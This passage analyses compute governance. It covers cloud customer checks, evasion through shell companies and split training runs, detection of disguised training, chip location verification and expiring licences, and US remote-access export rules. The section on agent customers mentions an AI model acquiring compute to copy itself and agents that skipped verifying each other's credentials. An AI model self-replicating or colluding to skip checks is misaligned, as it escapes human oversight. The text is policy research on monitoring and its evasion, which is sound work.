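A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the US state laws, would then equal about 70 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would be 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

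Few customers are likely to be near the threshold, because most use far less compute and the few developers who exceed it will probably do so by a wide margin. An order for thousands of chips also usually goes through a sales team, so the provider knows about it in advance.

But the conversion from chip-hours to FLOP is rough. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, or about 130 million chip-hours. With the 16-bit peak used here, about 38,000 chips would be enough. A provider could avoid undercounting by assuming that chips always work at full speed, which lowers the threshold to 28 million chip-hours, but it would then check some customers whose runs fall well short of 10²⁶. A customer's chip-hours also include experiments and abandoned attempts. According to Egan and Heim, developing a model can take two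 to four times as much compute as the final training run.

The provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and the names of its directors. It would also ask for the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The customer would explain in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who else will use it. The provider would check the answers against official registers and watch for later changes, such as when a customer that said it would run a finished model seems to be training one.

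Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would report some customers to the government. Warning signs include being on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source, large data flows to or from a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than the largest current models need.

### Shell companies, resellers and split orders

A shell company can give true answers to most of these questions. Its registration is valid and its director is a real person, though perhaps one acting for someone else. Official registers may not help much. LoPucki argues that governments often can't tell who controls the companies they charter.

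Bayern's company without members would have to leave the list of beneficial owners empty, and a careful provider would treat that as a reason to refuse it as a customer. His variant with 1,000 scattered members is harder to spot, because an ordinary company with many small shareholders can also have no owner with more than 25%, so the provider would have to ask who actually gives the instructions.

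Banks handle suspicious clients with "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns the client. A cloud provider can afford this for a customer about to spend $190 million, but can hardly afford it for someone renting eight chips.

Resellers cause a different problem, because the provider's customer isn't the user. If a neocloud rents 10,000 chips and divides them among 200 firms, the provider counts the work of all 200 together, which may trigger a check that none of them would need alone. A developer who rents from five resellers is undercounted, because each provider sees only part of the total. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into sublessors where relevant. Making each reseller carry out the checks and pass on its users' totals would be more reliable, because only the reseller has a contract with them. The US Commerce Department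 proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers, but it had not adopted the rule by March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

Banks have also long dealt with structuring, in which customers split up transactions to avoid being reported. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people spread their money over several days or accounts. An AI developer could similarly train part of a model at one provider and then move it to another to stay below the compute threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer can compute, as well as the total compute used. A customer that uses 38,000 H100s for nine days reaches only a tenth of the threshold, but a cluster that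 large would justify some questions from the provider.

A developer could also train at several providers at once to stay below a compute threshold at each one. Heim and colleagues argue that setting the threshold slightly above current models would make this impractical. The next generation usually needs about ten times the compute, so the developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough spare capacity and go unnoticed at all of them.

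Newer training methods have weakened this reply, because separate clusters no longer need to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves less of a pattern in the network traffic for a provider to recognise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such methods keep scaling, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. As one countermeasure, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends requiring smaller clusters to be registered if they exceed a limit on computing speed, memory or both.

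Providers could also compare their records. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on what they consider realistic assumptions about providers' abilities. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* suggests that the government could run this exchange of records.

Competition law may restrict what rival providers can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, which is a hopeful precedent. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, could also help because it lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. But if a developer used a separate shell company for each provider, the providers would find no match unless they also compared beneficial owners.

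### When the customer's representative is software

An AI agent with valid credentials, like the one behind the DN42 bill, passes all these checks, and none of them would prompt a provider to ask whether a person or a program is placing the orders.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider that a customer might be an AI model seeking extra compute to copy itself, like a computer worm, and say that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. Their main scheme would rarely apply this check to an agent, because an agent on a single eight-chip server stays far below the threshold for checks. They also mention a tiered scheme, with a light check on every account and a thorough one above the threshold. The light check might stop an agent from opening an account without human help, since AI models failed the identity check in RepliBench.

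To detect a stolen account, a provider has to check how it is used. The sudden jump in the three-person agency's bill, for example, would have stood out in the provider's billing records.

If software places the order openly, a provider would need to know more than Egan and Heim's form asks:

- Which person or company answers for what the agent does?
- What proves that they authorised it, and is the authority still valid today?
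- What may it rent, for how long, and up to what total cost?
- May it pass its authority on to other agents, or to copies of itself?
- Whom can the provider call at night, and can that person stop the agent?

Researchers and standards bodies are working on credentials that would provide some of these answers. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that people identify themselves by something they are, have or know, all of which belongs to one body that nobody can easily copy. An agent can't prove who it is in the same way, because anyone with its files and keys can run a second copy. The survey therefore describes credentials that tie each agent to a human or organisational owner, and practices for keeping an owner on record for every identity.

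*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this link "identity binding". Someone authenticates the identity of a person or company, then connects it to a particular agent or its actions. The name need not be public. A provider might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while a court could obtain the name if it needed to.

Providers also need to know how far the agent's authority goes. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking every transaction against the organisation's own record of who may do what. The system reserves part of the agent's limit before it issues a single-use credential. Suppose ten copies of a company's agent share a $5,000 budget, and each orders $1,000 of compute at the same moment. Five orders would use up the budget and the other five would fail. If the system only checked the balance, it might approve all ten because the full $5,000 would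 still appear available.

Agents should not be in charge of these checks. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents could verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed to skip the step. AP2 avoids this weakness by running its checks in ordinary code.

There is no common standard for identifying agents yet. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has started work on identity and authorisation for agents, while firms that sell agent software increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. The paper also separates identity from reliability. With a perfect credential, AWS could have confirmed that the DN42 agent was acting for its operator, but not that its orders were sensible.

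### Telling training from inference

A provider can also examine how its machines behave, regardless of who is using them. The simplest clue is the order itself, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network is more likely than others to be training a large model.

Providers can learn more from readings taken while the machines run, because training and inference use them differently. In training, all the chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so they stay busy at a fairly constant level and traffic between servers follows a regular pattern. Little data enters or leaves the cluster. In inference, the load rises and falls with users' requests, and each request brings in some text and sends out an answer. Training also takes about three times as many operations as inference for the same amount of text, so it uses more energy.

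Reinforcement learning blurs the difference, because the model's attempts at its tasks are themselves inference.

Heim and colleagues propose combining readings with a declaration from the customer. Software would compare the two, and staff would follow up on mismatches and uncertain results. Earlier classifiers had distinguished AI workloads with about 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves, on a few types of machine. Heim and colleagues also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

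Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well such software works when the customer tries to fool it. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is, about once a second. The readings contain none of the customer's code or data, and taking them does not measurably slow the chip. An earlier method that used a more detailed measuring tool made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

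The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training jobs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference jobs. The remaining 185 were idle machines or other work, including scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Their classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a stretch of readings through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the forest combines the results. On 30-second stretches, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly labelled 98.9% of the training and mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training. When the researchers trained the classifier without data from one chip model and then tested it on that model, accuracy was above 99%.

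### When the customer hides the training

The 98.2% figure covers the kinds of disguise the classifier had already been trained on. A first version, trained only on ordinary jobs, recognised between none and all of the disguised training jobs, depending on how they were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them, and it always recognised a disguise after being trained on it.

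The most informative test measured how well the classifier detected disguises it had not seen. The researchers held back one of 20 families of disguise at a time, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing one. Detection averaged about 92%, and only five families fell below 90%. The worst result was 43%, for a disguise the researchers had designed after studying how the classifier worked.

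Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier detected it at least 99.6% of the time, because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable ways. This is encouraging, since every large run uses many chips. But the largest machine in the experiment had eight, and a run near the legal thresholds would use thousands across many servers. The researchers tested only Nvidia chips, and the kinds of training they list do not include reinforcement learning. Rahman works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict international limits on AI development, so independent tests would be especially useful. The team has published its programs and invited others to try to defeat the classifier.

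A customer who controls all the software on a server could alter the readings, which is one reason for proposals to build tamper-resistant reporting into the chip.

Hiding a training run costs money and can increase a machine's power use. In tests, a desktop computer running ordinary AI and scientific jobs drew 68 to 80 watts more at the wall socket than its graphics chip reported. With some disguised jobs, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because they kept the computer's main processor busy. A provider could notice the larger gap by metering the whole machine as well as the graphics chip.

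A developer that hides training among other work has to pay for that work too. If only a tenth of the compute goes into training, a $190 million run costs $1.9 billion. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this makes concealment uneconomic for the largest models. A company with millions of users may be an exception, because it has to run a lot of inference anyway and could hide training among it at little extra cost.

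### The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it is looking for something rare. Suppose that providers run 100,000 jobs a year on accelerators, and 20 of these are training runs large enough to concern a regulator. The classifier finds all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

(100,000 − 20) × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only 2% of the alarms are then real. If an inspector needs two days for each alarm, the regulator needs more than nine full-time inspectors to find 20 runs. At the 3.06% false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would need about 28. This problem is hard to see from their accuracy figure, because well over half of the jobs in their experiment were training runs.

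The true number of flagged jobs would be higher, because many customers train or adapt small models, and even a perfect classifier would flag these jobs although they don't interest the regulator. It therefore makes sense to sort jobs by size first. Suppose that only 500 of the 100,000 jobs use more than 1,000 chips, including the 20 that matter, and that the other 480 are inference or scientific work. A 1% false-alarm rate then produces about five false alarms, and four out of five alarms are real.

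Sorting by size misses a training run split into small parts. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting split runs depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines. To catch the parts, providers would have to examine smaller jobs, and most of the false alarms would come back.

A regulator can adjust the classifier's threshold for raising an alarm. Someone looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers. Reacting to single readings would also be a mistake. A 30-day job contains 86,400 half-minute stretches, and if the classifier misclassified 1% of them, it would flag an innocent customer 864 times. Looking at the pattern over several days would remove many of these errors, but not those caused by an unusual job that looks like training all the time.

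### Privacy and cost

Some customers keep their most valuable secrets on a provider's machines and have reason to object to monitoring. Heim and colleagues accept that even readings that exclude content could sometimes expose details of a customer's data. Governments could also use the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work. Foreign customers might move to providers in countries with less oversight in response.

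Their main reply is that the scheme would cover only a few large companies, whereas privacy laws mostly protect individuals. The provider could keep the records itself and disclose them only if it suspected a violation or received a legal order. Confidential computing, which uses a protected area of a chip that even the provider cannot look into, could reduce the conflict further. It could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this use in commercial data centres.

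Checking customers could also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms worldwide spent $274.1 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less, because it would involve a handful of large providers and customers who already have the necessary documents for their banks. But a scheme may also be cheap because nobody enforces it. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

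The replies to objections about privacy and cost hold only if the scheme is limited to very large customers. To find an AI agent on a single rented server, providers would have to check small customers too, including many private individuals. Heim and colleagues report that critics of the 2024 US proposal to identify all foreign customers called it ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers' competitiveness.

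Some of the largest AI developers also own their data centres, so no outside provider can report on them. Without other oversight, only Google could observe a training run in its own data centres, for example. A developer that is its own provider gains nothing by reporting itself, and providers that are close business partners of a developer may also prefer to keep quiet. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, or having regulators inspect these sites directly.

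## Checks built into chips and data centres

An inspector who visits a developer's data centre can check directly what is there, but learns little about what happens after the visit. Equipment in the chips or on the network cables could continue the monitoring. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports or limits how the chip is used.

Such checks matter most when the provider may be under suspicion. In late 2026 Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre in Shanghai. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A regulator who relied on that customer's records could have missed the move to Shanghai.

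Verifying compliance is harder between states that distrust each other. If the United States and China agreed to test every model above a certain size before releasing it, each would fear that the other was cheating, and neither would hand over its models or data to prove its own compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, describes the ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

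Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist at least as working prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Mechanism | What it could show or prevent | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
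|---|---|---|
| Location verification | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance requires R&D |
| Usage metering | How many operations a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Long use of a chip without approval | Requires R&D; shutting chips off remotely is politically speculative |
| Limits on linking chips | The assembly of large training clusters | Speculative in the chip; near-term through outside equipment |
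| Recording of cluster traffic | Whether declared work matches the data that went in and out | Not rated |

### How delay limits distance

In delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

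Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so:

distance ≤ 5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

If a chip replies to a message from a server in Singapore within 10 ms, it cannot be in Shanghai, some 3,800 km away, because a round trip over that distance takes at least 38 ms in fibre. Radio signals are faster, travelling about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out Shanghai.

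A slow reply proves much less, because congestion and indirect cable routes add delay. A chip in Malaysia with a poor connection might take 40 ms to answer and fail the check without having moved. The chip's holder can also add delay on purpose to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer, because they can't speed up the signal. Using several servers narrows down where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them.

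The method locates the private key rather than the chip itself, so if someone copied the key out of the chip, another machine could answer in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that location tracking may not require new hardware, but that it is unclear whether current chips protect their keys well enough against physical attack.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait.

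Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough to run the location checks, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. But a location reading, like an electricity meter reading, doesn't show who is using the chip.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has monitoring software that does part of this. The company first presented it as optional. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that Nvidia described it mainly as a way to track GPU health and inventory and said it was not a "kill switch". The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

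According to Nvidia's technical description, customers install a small open-source program on their servers. The program reads power use, temperature, errors and settings, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change the server's configuration. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it also supports attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its firmware and Nvidia compares the report with the expected values every day. Hopper chips, which include the H100, can run the program but do not support attestation.

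The location estimate uses network delay as well as the other readings. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, explains that the chip's built-in certificate signs all these readings before the software sends them to Nvidia.

In November 2026 Nvidia began making the optional software mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check chips at customers' sites.

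Nvidia gave no start date. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company did not explain exactly how it would verify location during an audit. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reported that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

Coverage is also small. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That would be about 0.6% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 if they were all H100s, or about 1.4% if they were all B200s. Customers likely to divert chips are also less likely than others to have volunteered. The new requirement should help, but it covers only neoclouds, so a shell company that buys servers and never rents them out could fall outside it.

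The industry has disagreed about whether location checks can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), which recounts Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, says that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The November announcement makes it hard to argue that the checks are infeasible for cooperative customers, but no public test has yet tried them on customers who want to deceive the software.

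### Metering and expiring licences

Chip-hours give a provider only a rough estimate of how much computing a customer has done. A meter in the chip could count the operations directly. It would not show what the operations were for, and someone would still have to add up the readings from all the chips in a training run.

The cheapest of the three designs Ansari compares would use the performance counters already in the H100, but these are also the easiest to tamper with, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

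The third design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the circuit disables the part of the chip it controls. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the design would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that the circuits can be that small once they include protection against attacks.

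Petrie's allowance is a form of expiring licence. In a simpler version, the regulator signs a file that contains the chip's identity and an expiry date, and the chip checks the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the chip needs no internet connection, since someone can bring the file on a drive. The regulator could make renewal depend on the chip having reported its location or its use. Location checks alone don't show whether a chip that stops answering has been stolen, broken or switched off, but a stolen chip that needs a licence stops being useful when the licence expires, whether or not anyone finds it.

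The length of the licence determines how much computing a thief can do at full speed. Suppose someone steals the cluster of 758 H100s the day after its 30-day licences were renewed. At 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it could do about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP in the remaining 29 days, less than a thirteenth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a scheme by RAND researchers, chips with expired licences would then run at 1% of their normal performance, and the cluster would need about a century to reach the threshold.

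Intel has sold something similar, a service called Intel On Demand that lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor. But a state might gain a military advantage by cheating on a treaty, so it would put far more effort into cheating than a customer trying to save some money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that licences in the firmware of current chips are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help.

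### Limits on linking chips

A regulator could also try to keep clusters small by limiting communication between chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that this could make large training runs impractical without affecting inference, which needs far less communication between chips. In one proposal, chips could communicate freely within an approved group, or "pod", but only at less than 1 GB per second with chips outside it.

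Suppose two pods are training copies of a model with 400 billion parameters, and each must send the other a full set of parameter changes. At two bytes per parameter, each set is 800 GB, which takes more than 13 minutes to send at 1 GB per second. Ordinary large training runs exchange changes every few seconds, so the limit would slow them down more than a hundredfold.

But INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged changes only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a 13-minute transfer would add about a third to the training time, or less if the chips kept calculating during the transfer. Developers can also compress the changes. INTELLECT-1 was a much smaller model, and nobody has shown that such rare exchanges work as well for the largest ones. Still, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* acknowledges that such improvements are the main threat to linking limits. A stricter limit would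 offset some of these improvements but could hurt scientific computing, which also uses linked chips. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs while sparing legitimate work.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Network equipment can supply evidence without any change to the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for a data centre whose operator wants to prove to inspectors that it is running only declared work. Some of the team belong to Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab. Their scheme works as follows:

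1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway evens out the timing of each packet of data and rewrites the free fields in its header, where a sender could hide a message. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses, in a digital version of tossing a coin.
3. It computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes but does not reveal it. The inspectors receive the hash, and the operator keeps the content.
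4. An optical splitter, which contains no processor, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The operator can check that they receive only hashes.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching content to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that the results agree. The inspectors never see the content.

The splitter means that neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. The equipment should also be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far it exists only as a design, and the secure facility in step 5 is a separate, unsolved problem. Reruns of an AI model can also give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated.

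Random sampling works well against frequent lies. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one 96% of the time, however much traffic there is.

A single theft of a secretly trained model would be harder to catch. One 100-gigabit link at full capacity carries about 32 million GB in 30 days, and an 800 GB model would make up 0.0025% of that. Assuming records of equal size, 3,200 checks would have about an 8% chance of finding part of the model, and inspectors would need about 130,000 checks for a 96% chance. A rule that flags unusually large outgoing transfers would probably be more efficient, unless the operator sent the model out in small pieces.

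The gateway also doesn't stop undeclared work. It is meant to keep the results from leaving, so an operator could still train a secret model and use it inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical monitoring to ensure no cable or radio link bypasses the gateway. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes further protections, such as repeating the calculations on several different trusted machines and wiping the cluster's memory.

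### Six layers for an agreement between states

Each mechanism has gaps, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six kinds of evidence. The RAND working paper, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
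|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most detailed view of what the chips are doing | A state may not trust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Some versions work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters, with recalculation | Can work with existing chips | Needs separate trusted clusters and more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
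| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | One state can act alone | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

Suppose a state secretly trains a model in a declared data centre and has altered the chips so that they report only inference. Taps on the cables between the chips would show traffic that inference can't explain. If the state also fooled the taps, power meters might show that the chips were doing more work than it had declared. And if it trained the model at a hidden site, where inspectors had installed no equipment, an employee could still report it, or a foreign intelligence agency could find it.

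The benefit of using several layers depends on their failing independently. If three layers each have a 70% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. If there is also a 20% chance that the violation is at a hidden site, and all three layers rely on equipment at declared sites, the chance of detection falls to 78%. A fourth device at the declared sites, with the same 70% chance, would add less than 2 percentage points, so money spent on protecting whistleblowers might do more good.

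Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance much sooner. Ansari similarly concludes that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, while on-site inspections are possible today.

### Objections and replies

Any function that can report on a chip or disable it is also a target for hackers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips after calls in the United States for location checks. Nvidia strongly denies that its chips have backdoors. Its location software is open source, so customers can see what it collects, and read-only, so a successful attack on it should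 do less damage than one on a licence system that can disable chips. That lower risk is a good reason to build location checks without a shut-off function. But the protected areas in ordinary processors have had repeated security flaws, so a promise that new functions will be safe deserves some scepticism.

Foreign buyers may object even if the functions are secure. Under Nvidia's November requirement, neoclouds outside the United States must prove where their chips are, while their American competitors need not. Buyers who resent this could switch to Chinese chips as those improve, and the checks would then cover a smaller share of the world's compute. Petrie and colleagues suggest that all or most of a chosen group of governments should have to approve each expiring licence, so that no single country controls them, though nobody has put a detailed design into practice. Baker and colleagues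 suggest that buyers could also benefit, because the United States might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules if it could verify how customers use exported chips.

Checks built into new chips don't cover chips already sold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that location checks and licences don't exist on current hardware and can't be added without suitable firmware, leaving a gap that will last as long as those chips remain in use. Fleet Intelligence has since narrowed the gap for location, at least for Hopper and later chips whose owners cooperate. Network taps and power sensors can also cover older chips. The gap also shrinks as the total stock grows. If the world's computing power doubled every year, today's chips would provide an eighth of it after three years. Metering would take longer to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to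 four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

A chip's owner can also attack it physically in a laboratory. Existing security features mainly protect one cloud customer's data from another, and RAND researchers warn that these features don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack. Ansari replies that a company trying to avoid a reporting duty will usually give up if cheating costs more than complying, while a state can probably defeat the protection on any single chip but would find it slow and expensive to do the same to thousands. Tampering would only need to leave traces that inspectors could find later, much as international nuclear inspectors use seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Seals would not help against a state that altered the chips' design or manufacture, because every chip would then leave the factory with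 the same hidden flaw.

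## What the law asks of those who supply compute

Since 19 November 2026, US law has required suppliers of advanced chips for data centres outside the United States to find out who will use the chips over the internet. This requirement relies on customer records rather than on anything inside the chip. Most of the checks described so far are only proposals, and Nvidia's location software is a condition that one company sets for doing business.

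The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the requirements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and may change after public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Renting what a company could not buy

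Under the rules BIS released in October 2023, anyone exporting advanced chips to a company headquartered in China needed a licence, wherever the chips were going. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the aim was to stop such companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries. But they could still rent chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

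National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing power to China.

### The 12,000,000 TPP trigger

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Being aware of a high probability of this counts as knowledge. The rule applies to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran.

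The trigger equals 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s would also reach it. An operator that replaces old chips with the same number of new ones could therefore reach the trigger without taking on any new customers.

TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. A Chinese company that rents 758 H100s for a day crosses the trigger. One that rents 757 for years does not, even though those chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just over a year at the efficiency assumed earlier. A trigger based on speed helps suppliers because they can count chips to check it before a job starts.

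Chips are counted together across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single whole through a physical or digital link. An operator with three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies would have 900 in total and need a licence. WilmerHale's account suggests that the chips rented to all covered companies count together, so the operator would need a licence even if each site had a different Chinese tenant.

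The trigger is harder to apply to unconnected operators. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of five of them and have 3,500 chips without any single operator reaching the trigger. If the company then joined the clusters over the internet to train one model, BIS might argue that this linked the data centres, but the operators might not know that the clusters had been joined.

### What suppliers have to find out

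A chip supplier has to look past its own customer to the customer's customers. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, it needs information from the data centre on the following points:

- how much computing power goes, or will go, to covered companies, including through linked sites
- what checks the data centre makes on its customers
- whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls any of those customers, directly or indirectly
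- whether other customers are training models for covered companies or supplying models to them

The last point comes from BIS's explanation of the rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. It addresses cases such as a French company renting the chips and training a model for a Chinese client.

A data centre operator that refuses to answer, or cannot, raises a red flag. BIS then presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is probably the strongest part of the rule, because it removes the advantage of not asking. It also makes things difficult for operators that have promised their tenants confidentiality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information they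 now need.

Even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that one will be needed if the chips are later put to a restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that whoever then uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must apply for the licence.

### Five countries and one exception

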